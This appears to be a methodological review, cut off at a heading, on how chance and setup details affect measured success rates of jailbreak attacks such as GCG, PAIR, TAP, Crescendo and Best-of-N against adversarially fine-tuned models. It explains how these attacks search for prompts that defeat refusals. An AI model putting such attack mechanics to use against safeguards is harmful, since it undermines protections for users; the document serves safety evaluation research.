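# Run-to-run variance in adversarial fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks on language models

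## What a robustness comparison measures and where chance enters

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing email. A jailbreak attack rewords or extends such a request until the model answers it. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model further on these altered requests so that it refuses them too.

Several research groups have proposed such methods since 2024, and each new paper has to show that its method beats the earlier ones, usually by comparing two percentages. Suppose a model trained with method A gives harmful answers to 5 of 40 attacked requests, and a model trained with method B to 8 of 40. A paper would report attack success rates of 12.5% and 20% and call A more robust. But the difference is only three requests, and each percentage comes from a long procedure in which chance enters at several points. When is such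 a difference evidence about the methods rather than about the single run of each?

### From base model to success rate

The procedure starts from an existing chat model, such as Zephyr-7B or Llama 3 8B, which serves as the base model. Researchers then fine-tune it, most often with a version of the training objective that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *HarmBench*. One part of this objective raises the probability of a refusal to an attacked request, and another lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer to the same request. The last part trains on ordinary conversations, because without it the model can degenerate into refusing everything, as Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

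Each training step contains a small attack of its own. An inner search looks for a change to the request that makes the harmful answer more likely, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights so that the model refuses in spite of the change. The four methods that recur in this literature differ mainly in where the inner search may make its changes:

- R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), from Mazeika and colleagues, changes the text itself. It trains on requests that end in a suffix found by GCG, an attack that searches for harmful-answer-inducing strings of tokens (the word fragments a model reads).
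- CAT (continuous adversarial training), from Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token. This is far cheaper than a search over text, though most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text that a user could type.
- LAT (latent adversarial training) perturbs hidden states, the numbers that the model computes in its inner layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, brought it to language models, and Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the perturbation at specific harmful answers.
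- MixAT, the method of *MIXAT* (2025), paraphrases the harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase.

Testing begins with a request set, the list of harmful requests on which researchers compute the success rate. HarmBench contains 510 requests, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100. Many papers use only part of a benchmark. Xhonneux and colleagues used the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set because strong attacks take too much computing time to run on all of them.

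An attack then tries to obtain a harmful answer to each request. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches for a suffix to add to the request. It uses the target model's gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the probability of a harmful answer, and combines these estimates with random candidate swaps. Attacks such as PAIR, TAP and Crescendo use a second language model to write and revise the prompts. Repeated-sampling attacks such as Best-of-N send many randomly altered copies of a request and succeed if any copy obtains a harmful answer.

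The target model answers the attacked request, and a judge labels the answer harmful or not. The judge is usually another language model, though some papers use a simple rule, such as a search for refusal phrases. HarmBench counts an answer as harmful if it shows the model attempting the harmful task. Code that does not run can therefore count as a success, since the benchmark is meant to measure the model's safeguards, not its programming ability. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of requests that get an answer labelled harmful.

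A stricter test of a defence is the at-least-one success rate, the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks, or of several runs, succeeded. It is at least as high as the highest single rate among them, and can be much higher. For example, if each try has an independent 10% chance of getting a harmful answer to a request, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Because this rate and the single-try rate measure different things, papers that report one should not be ranked against papers that report the other.

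A low ASR is also not enough for a good defence, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore ask that papers always report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside robustness. Researchers commonly measure it with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous. "More robust" is best read as "lower ASR at a comparable level of helpfulness", and chance can affect measured helpfulness as easily as ASR.

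### Five draws behind one number

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in machine learning generally, a benchmark score is one realisation of a random variable, so repeating the same procedure could give a different value. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) makes the same argument about ASR, and adds that most papers run a single seed (the number that starts a random process) and report the result as if it were deterministic. For an adversarially fine-tuned model, that single result depends on five separate random draws.

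A set of 40 test requests stands in for the much larger range of things that malicious users might ask. Another 40 would have contained a different mix of easy and hard cases, so the result depends on which requests were selected. This is true even when the test uses the first 40 on a list, which is an arbitrary choice even though it isn't random.

**The training seed.** CAT trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in a LoRA experiment on another subject, the seed sets the starting values of one of those matrices and the order of the training examples. Adversarial methods add more random choices. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests, samples eight of them at each step and periodically resets a random fifth of the pool. MixAT picks its paraphrases at random from 40 persuasion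 strategies and randomly decides whether a training batch gets paraphrased or plain requests. Two runs of the same recipe therefore train on different attacks in a different order and produce different models.

Some of the variance comes from the attack's own random choices. GCG samples its candidate token swaps, and an LLM-driven attacker samples the text of its prompts. An attack that fails on a request in one run may succeed in another, even with the target model unchanged.

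**The sampled answer.** Chat models normally pick each next token at random from a probability distribution, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents requests that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, depending on seed and temperature. Most robustness papers avoid this random sampling by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. This makes the evaluation more repeatable, but Beyer and colleagues point out that deployed chatbots do not work this way, so the measured model behaves differently from the one people use. Monteuuis and colleagues also saw some models vary their output even under greedy decoding.

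If a language model acts as the judge and samples its output, it may call a borderline answer harmful one time and safe the next. At temperature zero, it should give the same text the same verdict every time.

This list assumes a fixed recipe. Bouthillier and colleagues also count the tuning of hyperparameters, such as learning rate and perturbation strength, as a source of variation, because another round of tuning would give different values. Studies of adversarial fine-tuning rarely repeat the tuning. They can reasonably omit this step when comparing two published recipes, but the omission is harder to justify when the claim is about the idea behind a recipe.

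What a "second run" redraws depends on the point at which researchers re-enter the pipeline.

| Draw | Judge the same answers again | Answer the same prompts again | Run the attack again | Train the model again, then attack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | same | same | same | same |
| Training seed | same | same | same | new |
| Attack's random choices | same | same | new | new |
| Sampled answer | same | new | new | new |
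| Judge's verdict | new | new | new | new |

With greedy decoding, the same prompts should produce the same answers, so answers vary only because a new attack run produces new prompts. Likewise, a judge at temperature zero changes its verdict only when the text it is judging changes. Readers most easily overlook the top row. All four kinds of repetition normally use the same request set, so even a paper that repeats everything else has drawn its requests only once.

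Papers that do repeat runs differ in what they repeat. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes a defence based on rescaling a model's weights, computes its main safety rates from one generation run per configuration, then repeats the GCG evaluation with five seeds. Those repeats vary the attack and the answers while the models stay fixed. *MIXAT* attacks unchanged models three times in one check and trains MixAT with three different seeds in another. Sheshadri and colleagues report averages over three random seeds, which was more than most papers in the field offered at the time. Error bars in these papers therefore measure different kinds of variation, and a reader has to check which sources of randomness each one includes.

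### Chance and systematic difference

Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example in which a judge labels ten answers, always marking seven as harmful and marking each of the other three as harmful with probability one half. One pass may give an ASR of 70% and another 100%. The attack, model and answers are identical, so the difference comes only from chance in the judge's labels. The average over many passes approaches 85%.

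A judge's errors can also bias a comparison in a way that more repeats won't fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, construct a case with two systems that each give a harmful answer half of the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but most of its mistakes on one system are missed harmful answers, while most of its mistakes on the other are harmless answers flagged as harmful. The expected measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. More repeats would only estimate this 14-point gap more precisely, even though the two systems are equally safe.

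This worry applies especially to defences, because adversarial fine-tuning changes how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues warn that a newly defended model's answers may fall well outside the judge's training data. They also find systematic differences in the chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a user's message) and in the rules for which tokens an attack may use. The choice of attack can also bias a comparison. R2D2 trains against GCG, so testing only with GCG will overstate its relative robustness. Mazeika and colleagues themselves found its advantage less pronounced against other kinds of attack, such as PAIR and TAP.

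Putting the two kinds of error together, the difference between two reported success rates has three parts:

reported difference = true difference between the methods + systematic error + chance error

The true difference between two methods is the difference between the average success rates they would reach over infinitely many training runs, requests, attack runs and answers, with every verdict correct. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a reported ASR is an estimate of an underlying quantity, which researchers have to define before they can estimate it, and that the comparison that matters is between these quantities. If two papers define success differently, their ASRs may not be comparable even if both were measured accurately.

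Which of the last two terms a source of error belongs to depends on what the researchers vary. For example, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a panel of judges on a safety benchmark and can therefore measure how much of the variance comes from the choice of judge. A paper that uses one judge throughout can't detect the disagreement between judges, and all its results are shifted in the direction of that judge's bias.

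The same is true of the training seed, which matters more when comparing training methods. If a group trains one model with method A and one with method B, then attacks each a hundred times, the randomness in the attacks averages out. The randomness in training does not, because every repeat uses the same two models. The group learns quite precisely which of these two models is harder to attack with these requests, which is useful to somebody who wants to deploy one of them. The result supports the claim that A is the better method only if new training runs of A and B would produce models much like these two.

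## One attack, one model, different published success rates

Groups that propose a new attack or defence usually rerun older attacks for comparison, so the literature contains many unplanned repetitions of the same experiment. When several groups attack the same released model, the training seed is fixed, so their success rates can differ only because of the requests, the attack, the sampled answers, the judge, or some other detail of the setup.

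### Five success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published success rates for GCG against Llama-2-7B, an open-weight chat model from Meta: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. All five are for requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests. The first rate comes from the paper that introduced GCG, and the others come from later papers by Guo et al., Liu et al., Zhu et al. and Paulus et al. *Sockpuppetting* attributes the spread to GCG's "stochastic nature", meaning its random choice of candidate token swaps. If this is right, one run of GCG is very weak evidence about a model, since another run's success rate could differ by 64 percentage points.

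*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two forms of GCG. One searches for a separate suffix for each request, and the other searches for a single suffix that works on many requests, so that an attacker can reuse it. The 88% success rate is for the shared suffix, measured on the same 25 requests used to find it. On 100 new requests, that suffix succeeded 84% of the time. Separate suffixes succeeded on only 56% of the first 100 AdvBench requests. A later group that attacked each request separately and got 50% would therefore have replicated the original 56% fairly well, even though its figure is 38 points below the 88%.

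When an attack runs a separate search for each of 100 requests, lucky and unlucky searches largely cancel out. If the searches are independent, the success rate has a standard error of at most 5 points, even if each group also draws its own random 100 requests from the benchmark. Chance could therefore easily make two such experiments differ by 10 points, but it would almost never produce the 44-point gap between 68% and 23.7%.

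With a shared suffix, the success rate depends much more on luck, because a single search determines the outcome on all 100 requests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report a probable example on another model, Qwen3-8B. Their variant of GCG, which builds a shared suffix one token at a time, got a harmful answer to only one request in 100. They suspect that the optimisation failed, since the search ended much further from its target than their other searches on that model.

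When results vary by chance, selective reporting can also bias published success rates upward. For their tests on commercial models, Zou and colleagues ran one of their shared-suffix searches twice with different seeds and published the better result for each model. The better of two random results is on average higher than a single one, so a group that runs the search once should expect a lower success rate.

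Randomness could therefore explain a large part of the spread only if some of the later figures also come from shared suffixes. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list only the percentages, so readers can't tell from their list whether this is the case. They don't give the form of the attack, the subset of requests, the number of steps, the judge or the chat template, and any of these could differ between the papers.

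The number of steps alone can vary widely between attacks with the same name. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidate swaps per step, or 256,000 candidates for each separately attacked request. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their defended text classifiers with 10 steps of 128 candidates, 200 times fewer in total, and also called the attack GCG in their results table. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis stopped their searches early when no better candidate had appeared for a while, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the attack slightly.

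### The effect of implementation details

Beyer and colleagues varied such details deliberately. Their most striking result concerns a single whitespace token. Llama-2-7B begins every answer with this token, which disappears when software converts the tokens back to text. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a particular agreeable opening. If the code omits the whitespace token from that opening, the search targets a sequence that the model is very unlikely to produce, and much of the optimization is wasted on suppressing the whitespace.

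GCG reached a 91% success rate on 100 HarmBench requests after 250 steps with the token in place, and 63% without it. Beyer and colleagues write that leaving out the token lowers success "by 28%", which here means 28 percentage points (the relative drop is 31%). The mistake produces no error message, and the missing token is invisible in the printed answer, so a researcher who makes it will just see a model that looks harder to attack.

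The 91% has its own peculiarity. Beyer and colleagues judged the model's answer at every step of the search and counted a request as a success if any of those answers was harmful. This makes it an at-least-one rate over as many as 250 tries. The figures for this attack and model whose setup is known are as follows:

| Source | Search | Requests scored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | one shared suffix, 500 steps | the 25 AdvBench requests used in the search | 88% |
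| Zou and colleagues | the same shared suffix | 100 other AdvBench requests | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | one suffix per request, 500 steps | first 100 of AdvBench | 56% |
| Beyer and colleagues | one suffix per request, 250 steps, success at any step counts | first 100 of HarmBench | 91% |
| Beyer and colleagues | the same, with the whitespace token missing | first 100 of HarmBench | 63% |

These two papers alone span 35 points, and the known differences in setup are enough to make most of that unsurprising.

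In a second experiment, Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of GCG that a careful researcher might write. The reference version used Meta's recommended chat template, including its system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's text), and a strict filter against token sequences that no user could type. Each of the other rows changes one part of this setup.

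| Setup | ASR | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% | |
| Default template from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform | 85% | +8 points |
| Looser token filter from nanoGCG, a popular implementation | 78% | +1 |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% | −4 |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% | −6 |
| No system message | 47% | −30 |

Among the versions with a system message, success ranges from 71% to 85%. Beyer and colleagues emphasise this 14-point range, but the versions at its two ends differ in both template and weight precision, so it does not isolate the effect of either. They report one figure per version, each from 100 requests, and mention no repeats. Randomness in the search could make two runs of the same version differ by 5 or 6 points, so the changes of 1 to 8 points may be partly or wholly chance. Only the missing system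 message has an effect clearly too large to be chance.

The table is the best controlled comparison of GCG implementations among these papers, but it is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

Published success rates on the same model can differ even more. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with one GCG suffix per request. Their attack succeeded about as often as sending the requests unaltered, which worked less than 7% of the time. Even the weakest version in the table above reached 47%. The two groups used different benchmarks and judges, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis scored only one answer, to the finished prompt, while the other group scored an answer at every step. Neither paper shows which difference matters most.

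Another experiment by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggests that success rates also depend on the wording of the opening that the search aims for, a setting that papers seldom discuss. With the usual wording, a shared GCG suffix obtained harmful answers to about 7 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and a variant that builds up the suffix token by token did about equally badly. When they reworded the opening, the variant's success rate rose to close to 71%, the rate of the paper's new attack. Each figure comes from one search, so luck may have contributed, but rewording the opening also closed most of the gap to the new attack on Gemma-7B.

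The wording of the target opening matters even more for defended models. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin answering a harmless request with the usual opening, and found that several safety-trained models, including ones trained with CAT and LAT, were extremely unlikely to do so. They suspect that the training data contained similar openings. An attack that aims for this opening may then fail because the model has learned to avoid the phrase, while an attack that aims for a different opening would still succeed. More runs with the same opening would not correct this underestimate.

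### Retraining a published defence

When a model is trained with a defence, the training run can also differ between published results. *MIXAT* compares several defences and, for some of them, tests both the original group's released model and a new one trained with the public code. It uses 40 HarmBench requests in every test and reports the at-least-one rate over a direct request and six attacks.

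The largest discrepancy is for LAT on Llama-3-8B. The at-least-one rate was 40% (16 of 40 requests) for the released model, 67.5% (27 of 40) for the retrained model, and 90% for the undefended model. The retrained model therefore had less than half the protection of the released one. The paper reports a failed attempt to reproduce the released model's performance with the provided code.

| Llama-3-8B | Undefended | LAT, released | LAT, retrained |
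|---|---|---|---|
| At-least-one success rate | 90.0% | 40.0% | 67.5% |
| Success of GCG | 47.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| Success of PAIR | 67.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Success of human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 25.0% | 52.5% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98.0% | 63.6% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 79.1% | 73.1% | 57.9% |

The 27.5-point gap should not be attributed to a new training seed alone, because the other rows suggest that the two models differ in more than their seeds. The retrained model answers many more harmless requests than the released one, so part of its lower robustness may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse. It also does much worse on science questions, which a milder version of the same training would not explain.

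Several causes could explain this. Retraining uses new random choices, but it may also use a different version of the code, other hyperparameters, different numerical precision or another stopping point. The released model might also be the best of several that the original group trained, though nothing in *MIXAT* indicates that it was. Each model also faced its own run of every attack, which adds the attack's randomness to the comparison. One retrained model isn't enough to separate these causes. If several runs of the public code with fixed settings and different seeds gave results that clustered around 67% and never came near 40%, the seed would be an unlikely explanation.

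Numerical precision may be a particularly important source of these differences. *MIXAT* by default trains and tests models with weights compressed to 4 bits. In one check, it trained CAT on Zephyr-7B with and without this compression, then tested both models in compressed form. The at-least-one rate was 67.5% for the model trained with compression and 87.5% for the one trained without it. Here too the comparison involves two separate training runs, so the seed may account for some of the 20-point difference. Still, this easily overlooked setting could plausibly matter about as much as the choice between two defences.

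Other replications came closer, such as CAT on Zephyr-7B, where the released model had an at-least-one rate of 70% and the retrained one 67.5%, a difference of one request. The rates for individual attacks differed more. TAP succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the released model and 27.5% against the retrained one, while PAIR's success rate rose from 42.5% to 55%. Results also vary a good deal when attacks are repeated on one unchanged CAT model, so the close match in the overall rate may be partly luck.

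### How many requests and how many seeds

Small request sets make all of these comparisons harder. Beyer and colleagues name papers that use 40 requests (the CAT paper), 50, 100 and 159 (the paper that introduced Best-of-N). One changed verdict moves the success rate by 2.5 percentage points with 40 requests and by 0.6 with 159. Beyer and colleagues add that many papers explain poorly, or not at all, how they chose their subset of requests, so another group often cannot test on the same ones.

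Larger sets take a lot of compute to attack. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on the 240 HarmBench test requests that do not involve copyright would take six days per model on one A100 graphics processor. Training can take far less time. A LAT run on Llama-3-8B took 85 minutes on one H200 processor and cost about $7. For a method like this, the obstacle to reporting several training seeds is the compute needed to attack each resulting model, which a group could reduce by using faster attacks on the additional models.

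Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small sets. If an attack succeeds on nearly all of 50 requests that a model normally refuses, researchers don't need 500 to show that it works. This argument is fair for papers that demonstrate a new vulnerability, but much weaker for papers that rank two defences a few points apart.

Practice on seeds varies, even among recent papers on adversarial training:

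- Sheshadri and colleagues' averages over three seeds don't help a later group that downloads their Llama-3-8B model, since that group compares against one training run.
- The repeated runs in *MIXAT* cover only a few models. Its main comparison has one trained model per row, and its authors list randomness and the small number of requests among the study's main limitations.
- He and colleagues compare R2D2, CAT and LAT with their own method on 100 attacked examples. They state the seed with which they sampled the data, and their main table gives one figure for each model and attack, with no spread. For LAT they report the best setting from a search over layers and perturbation sizes, which may favour a lucky run.
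- Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, train classifiers of Bengali text to withstand reworded inputs. They acknowledge using one seed for all training and evaluation, and call replication with more seeds the most important next step for statistical rigour.
- Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, fine-tune a model that chooses between fixed options, and list a second seed among the planned runs that they did not carry out.

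The last two papers concern classification, not refusal, but they show how much an admission of this kind affects how a result should be read. Khan and P found that adversarial fine-tuning cut the success rate of unfamiliar injected sentences from 33% to 3%, and that of attacks that alter individual characters from 25% to 20%. A second seed would be unlikely to overturn the larger drop but could well change the smaller one. Their confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they come from resampling the test items, which leaves out variation between training runs.

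Ahmed and colleagues used a single seed, but their comparison of three training regimes is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because they averaged each regime's results over 20 trained classifiers (five models on four datasets). Training on all their attack types together gave the lowest success rate, or tied for it, against each of five attacks. Some margins are tiny, though, such as 20.7% against 20.9% for attacks that translate a sentence into English and back.

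These papers are too small a sample to estimate how common single-seed results are. Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty, and Monteuuis and colleagues make a similar remark about single seeds. Both are informed general judgements rather than systematic counts. Papers that use the same released model as a baseline also rely on the same training run. For example, *MIXAT* tests R2D2 only through its released Zephyr-7B model, and training another would take more than 100 GPU-hours.

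## How jailbreak attacks use randomness

Jailbreak attacks cannot try every possible prompt, so most try a random sample. How much this randomness affects the success rate depends mainly on whether later steps build on earlier ones and on what the attack does once an attempt succeeds.

### The random steps of GCG

GCG starts from a suffix of 20 tokens and changes one token per step. It measures progress by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the agreeable opening that it aims for. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each of the 500 steps goes as follows:

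1. For each of the 20 positions, the gradient gives an estimate of how every possible replacement token would change the loss. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens per position, or 5,120 possible swaps in total.
2. The program draws 512 swaps at random. For each one it picks a position and then a token from that position's shortlist, with equal probabilities.
3. The program computes the exact loss for each of the 512 altered suffixes and keeps the suffix with the lowest.

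Only the second part of a step uses random numbers. Its 512 draws include a few duplicates, so on average they cover about 487 different swaps, or 9.5% of the shortlist. The best swap on the shortlist therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of being drawn.

Two runs that start from the same suffix but use different seeds have the same shortlist at the first step. They choose the same swap only if the best swap that either run tests is in both samples. This happens about 5% of the time, so the runs usually diverge at the first step.

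The runs diverge further at the second step because the gradient depends on the current suffix. The two runs now have different shortlists, so even identical random draws would give them different candidates. Nothing in the algorithm brings the runs back together, so they will almost certainly end with different suffixes. Both suffixes may still work, since a model usually has many weaknesses. Whether the success rate changes depends on how many requests are so near the limit of what the attack can do that one search succeeds and another fails.

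Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, show that GCG runs can produce suffixes that differ widely in effectiveness. They ran GCG with default settings 1,200 times against Gemma2-2B, each time targeting a single AdvBench request, and tested the suffixes on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some of this spread comes from differences between the target requests rather than from chance. The results still show that a low loss on one request is a poor predictor of how widely a suffix will work.

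The choice of starting suffix also adds to the differences. GCG normally begins with the same row of exclamation marks in every run, but some attacks begin with a suffix from an earlier search. Chao and colleagues include such an attack in JailbreakBench. It succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 3% for GCG, though a hand-tuned prompt template accounts for part of this gap. The attack needed only 25 queries per request on average, not counting the search that produced the starting suffix. When others reuse that suffix, their results also depend on how well that one search happened to go.

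The strength of an attack also depends on when the search stops. When Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models and tried them on other models, success on the other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss kept improving. Stopping the same run after 250 or 500 steps would therefore give suffixes of different strength. If the attack stops as soon as it obtains a harmful answer, the length of the search is also random.

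In the shared-suffix form of GCG, the search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. A lucky start therefore leaves more steps for the later requests. Some attackers also restart a failed search, which gives them another chance after an unlucky run.

### Why a fixed seed may not be enough

Two GCG runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers, but their results may still differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary between runs.

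*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a sum in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078. But adding 1 and 0.0016 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

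A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). A different order can slightly change the sums. This usually has no effect, but it can change which token the model outputs when two are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but in another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

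In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's preferred token. They had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token choices on inputs processed one at a time, then repeated the choices in batches of 32. The preferred token changed 62 times (0.19%), always where the scores of the two leading tokens were within 0.05 of each other. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run, nothing changed. The rounding is therefore repeatable when the same calculation is done in the same shape.

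Changing one token can have large effects, because the model conditions every later token on it. When the same researchers had a model write whole solutions to maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one place when the batch size changed from 1 to 32. Yuan and colleagues measured how accuracy varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.9 percentage points on one set of competition maths problems and 0.9 on another. For a reasoning model, which writes much longer answers, it reached 9.2 points on the first set. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

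Researchers who use a hosted model cannot control the batch size. In an article that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says changing server load is the main reason that hosted models give different answers to identical requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation: the server may group a user's prompt with other users' prompts in one batch, and the batch size varies.

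Chao and colleagues found that randomness had very little effect on jailbreak results when they replayed finished attack prompts with greedy decoding. They describe it as usually negligible on local hardware. The success rate through a hosted service differed from the local rate by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

Direct tests of refusals are consistent with this. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed only the batch conditions for three small models. Automatic scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, but most of the changes he checked by hand were scoring errors, and he estimates the true rate at about 0.16%. At that rate, replaying a set of 100 requests would change one verdict about every six replays. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Changes went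 in both directions, so they partly cancel out in a success rate.

These findings concern replays, in which the prompt stays the same and a rounding difference can affect only the answer. In a search, rounding can also change the prompt. GCG compares 512 losses at each of 500 steps, and if the two best candidates are nearly tied at any step, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen and alter the rest of the search. Rerunning the same code with the same seed on a smaller GPU may require splitting the 512 candidates into smaller batches, which could be enough to produce a different suffix. None of these studies tested GCG for this effect, so its size is unknown, but results could vary by more than the 1 to 3 points from JailbreakBench when the whole attack is rerun.

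Software can remove most of this variation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the label had appeared to change. With standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. These routines slow inference, by about a factor of two according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. They are useful for checking somebody else's result, but a repeatable run still gives only one sample of the possible outcomes.

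### Attacks that a second language model writes

In PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, the second language model, the attacker, reads the earlier attempts before it writes the next prompt. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which repeats three calls:

1. The attacker writes a prompt. This text is always sampled, at temperature 1, to encourage variety.
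2. The target model answers. The general algorithm samples this answer as well, though the experiments used temperature zero.
3. The judge labels the answer. If the label is "harmful", the attack stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and tries again.

By default, PAIR runs 30 independent conversations of at most three rounds each, or up to 90 queries per request. Within a conversation, an early prompt affects all the later ones. PAIR's results can still vary when the target model and the judge are deterministic, because the attacker model samples its prompts.

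*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns the conversation into a tree. In each round, the attacker samples four new prompts for every branch. An evaluator model removes prompts that have drifted off topic, the target model answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as success. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring branches and deletes the others.

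A round can contain 40 prompts, but there are only nine possible failing scores, so some prompts must tie. The algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. That choice, or a small change in one score, can delete a branch that would have succeeded two rounds later.

Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that gradually approaches the harmful request. In the automated version from *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the attacker writes each turn after reading the target model's latest reply and a summary of it. The attacker also writes the summary, so the summary is another sampled text. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a later implementation in which a judge scores every reply between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds the first time a score passes 0.8. The conversation has at most eight turns. After a refusal, the attacker may delete the last exchange and try a different wording,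 but only twice.

The target model's own answers have more influence in Crescendo than in PAIR. PAIR sends each prompt to the target model without any history, whereas Crescendo's target model sees the conversation so far. If the model happens to give an unusually cooperative second answer, that answer stays in its input for the following turns.

| Attack | Random or arbitrary choices in one round | Usual end of the attack |
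|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 candidate swaps | after 500 steps |
| PAIR | attacker's prompt, target's answer*, judge's verdict* | first answer judged harmful, or 90 queries |
| TAP | four prompts per branch, target's answer*, off-topic verdicts and scores*, choice between tied branches | first answer scored 10, or ten rounds |
| Crescendo | attacker's turn, summary*, target's answer*, judge's score* | first score above the threshold, or the turn limit |
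| Best-of-N | alteration of the request, target's answer*, judge's verdict* | first answer judged harmful, or N tries |

\* Random only if the model samples this output. Greedy decoding removes the sampling, though not the rounding differences.

All of these attacks except GCG normally stop at the first answer the judge labels harmful. If the judge wrongly labels a harmful answer safe, the attack continues and may still succeed, but a harmless answer wrongly labeled harmful ends the attack and counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a judge that mislabels 1% of harmless answers. If the judge sees 50 harmless answers to each request and its errors are independent, the reported success rate would be 39.5% for an attack that never worked.

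In practice, a judge's errors are less evenly spread. The judge that Chao, Robey and colleagues chose for PAIR mislabelled 7% of harmless answers in their validation test. If it had made independent errors at that rate, nearly every request would have produced a false success within 90 tries. But PAIR's measured success rate against Claude-2 was 0% on 100 requests. The judge evidently made very few mistakes on Claude-2's answers, which were probably plain refusals. False successes are more likely to accumulate when the target model gives many evasive or half-relevant answers, as a model might after adversarial fine-tuning.

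Attacks that stop at the first success also count harmful answers obtained by chance. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that text prompts that had once obtained a harmful answer worked again only about 30% of the time on average when each was sent another 100 times at temperature 1. The average was 46% for Claude Sonnet and 15% for Gemini Pro. At temperature zero, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never.

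The original successes were real, and an attacker needs only one harmful answer. But the listed prompts were selected because they had succeeded, so a second group that sends each prompt once should expect a much lower success rate.

### The formula for K tries

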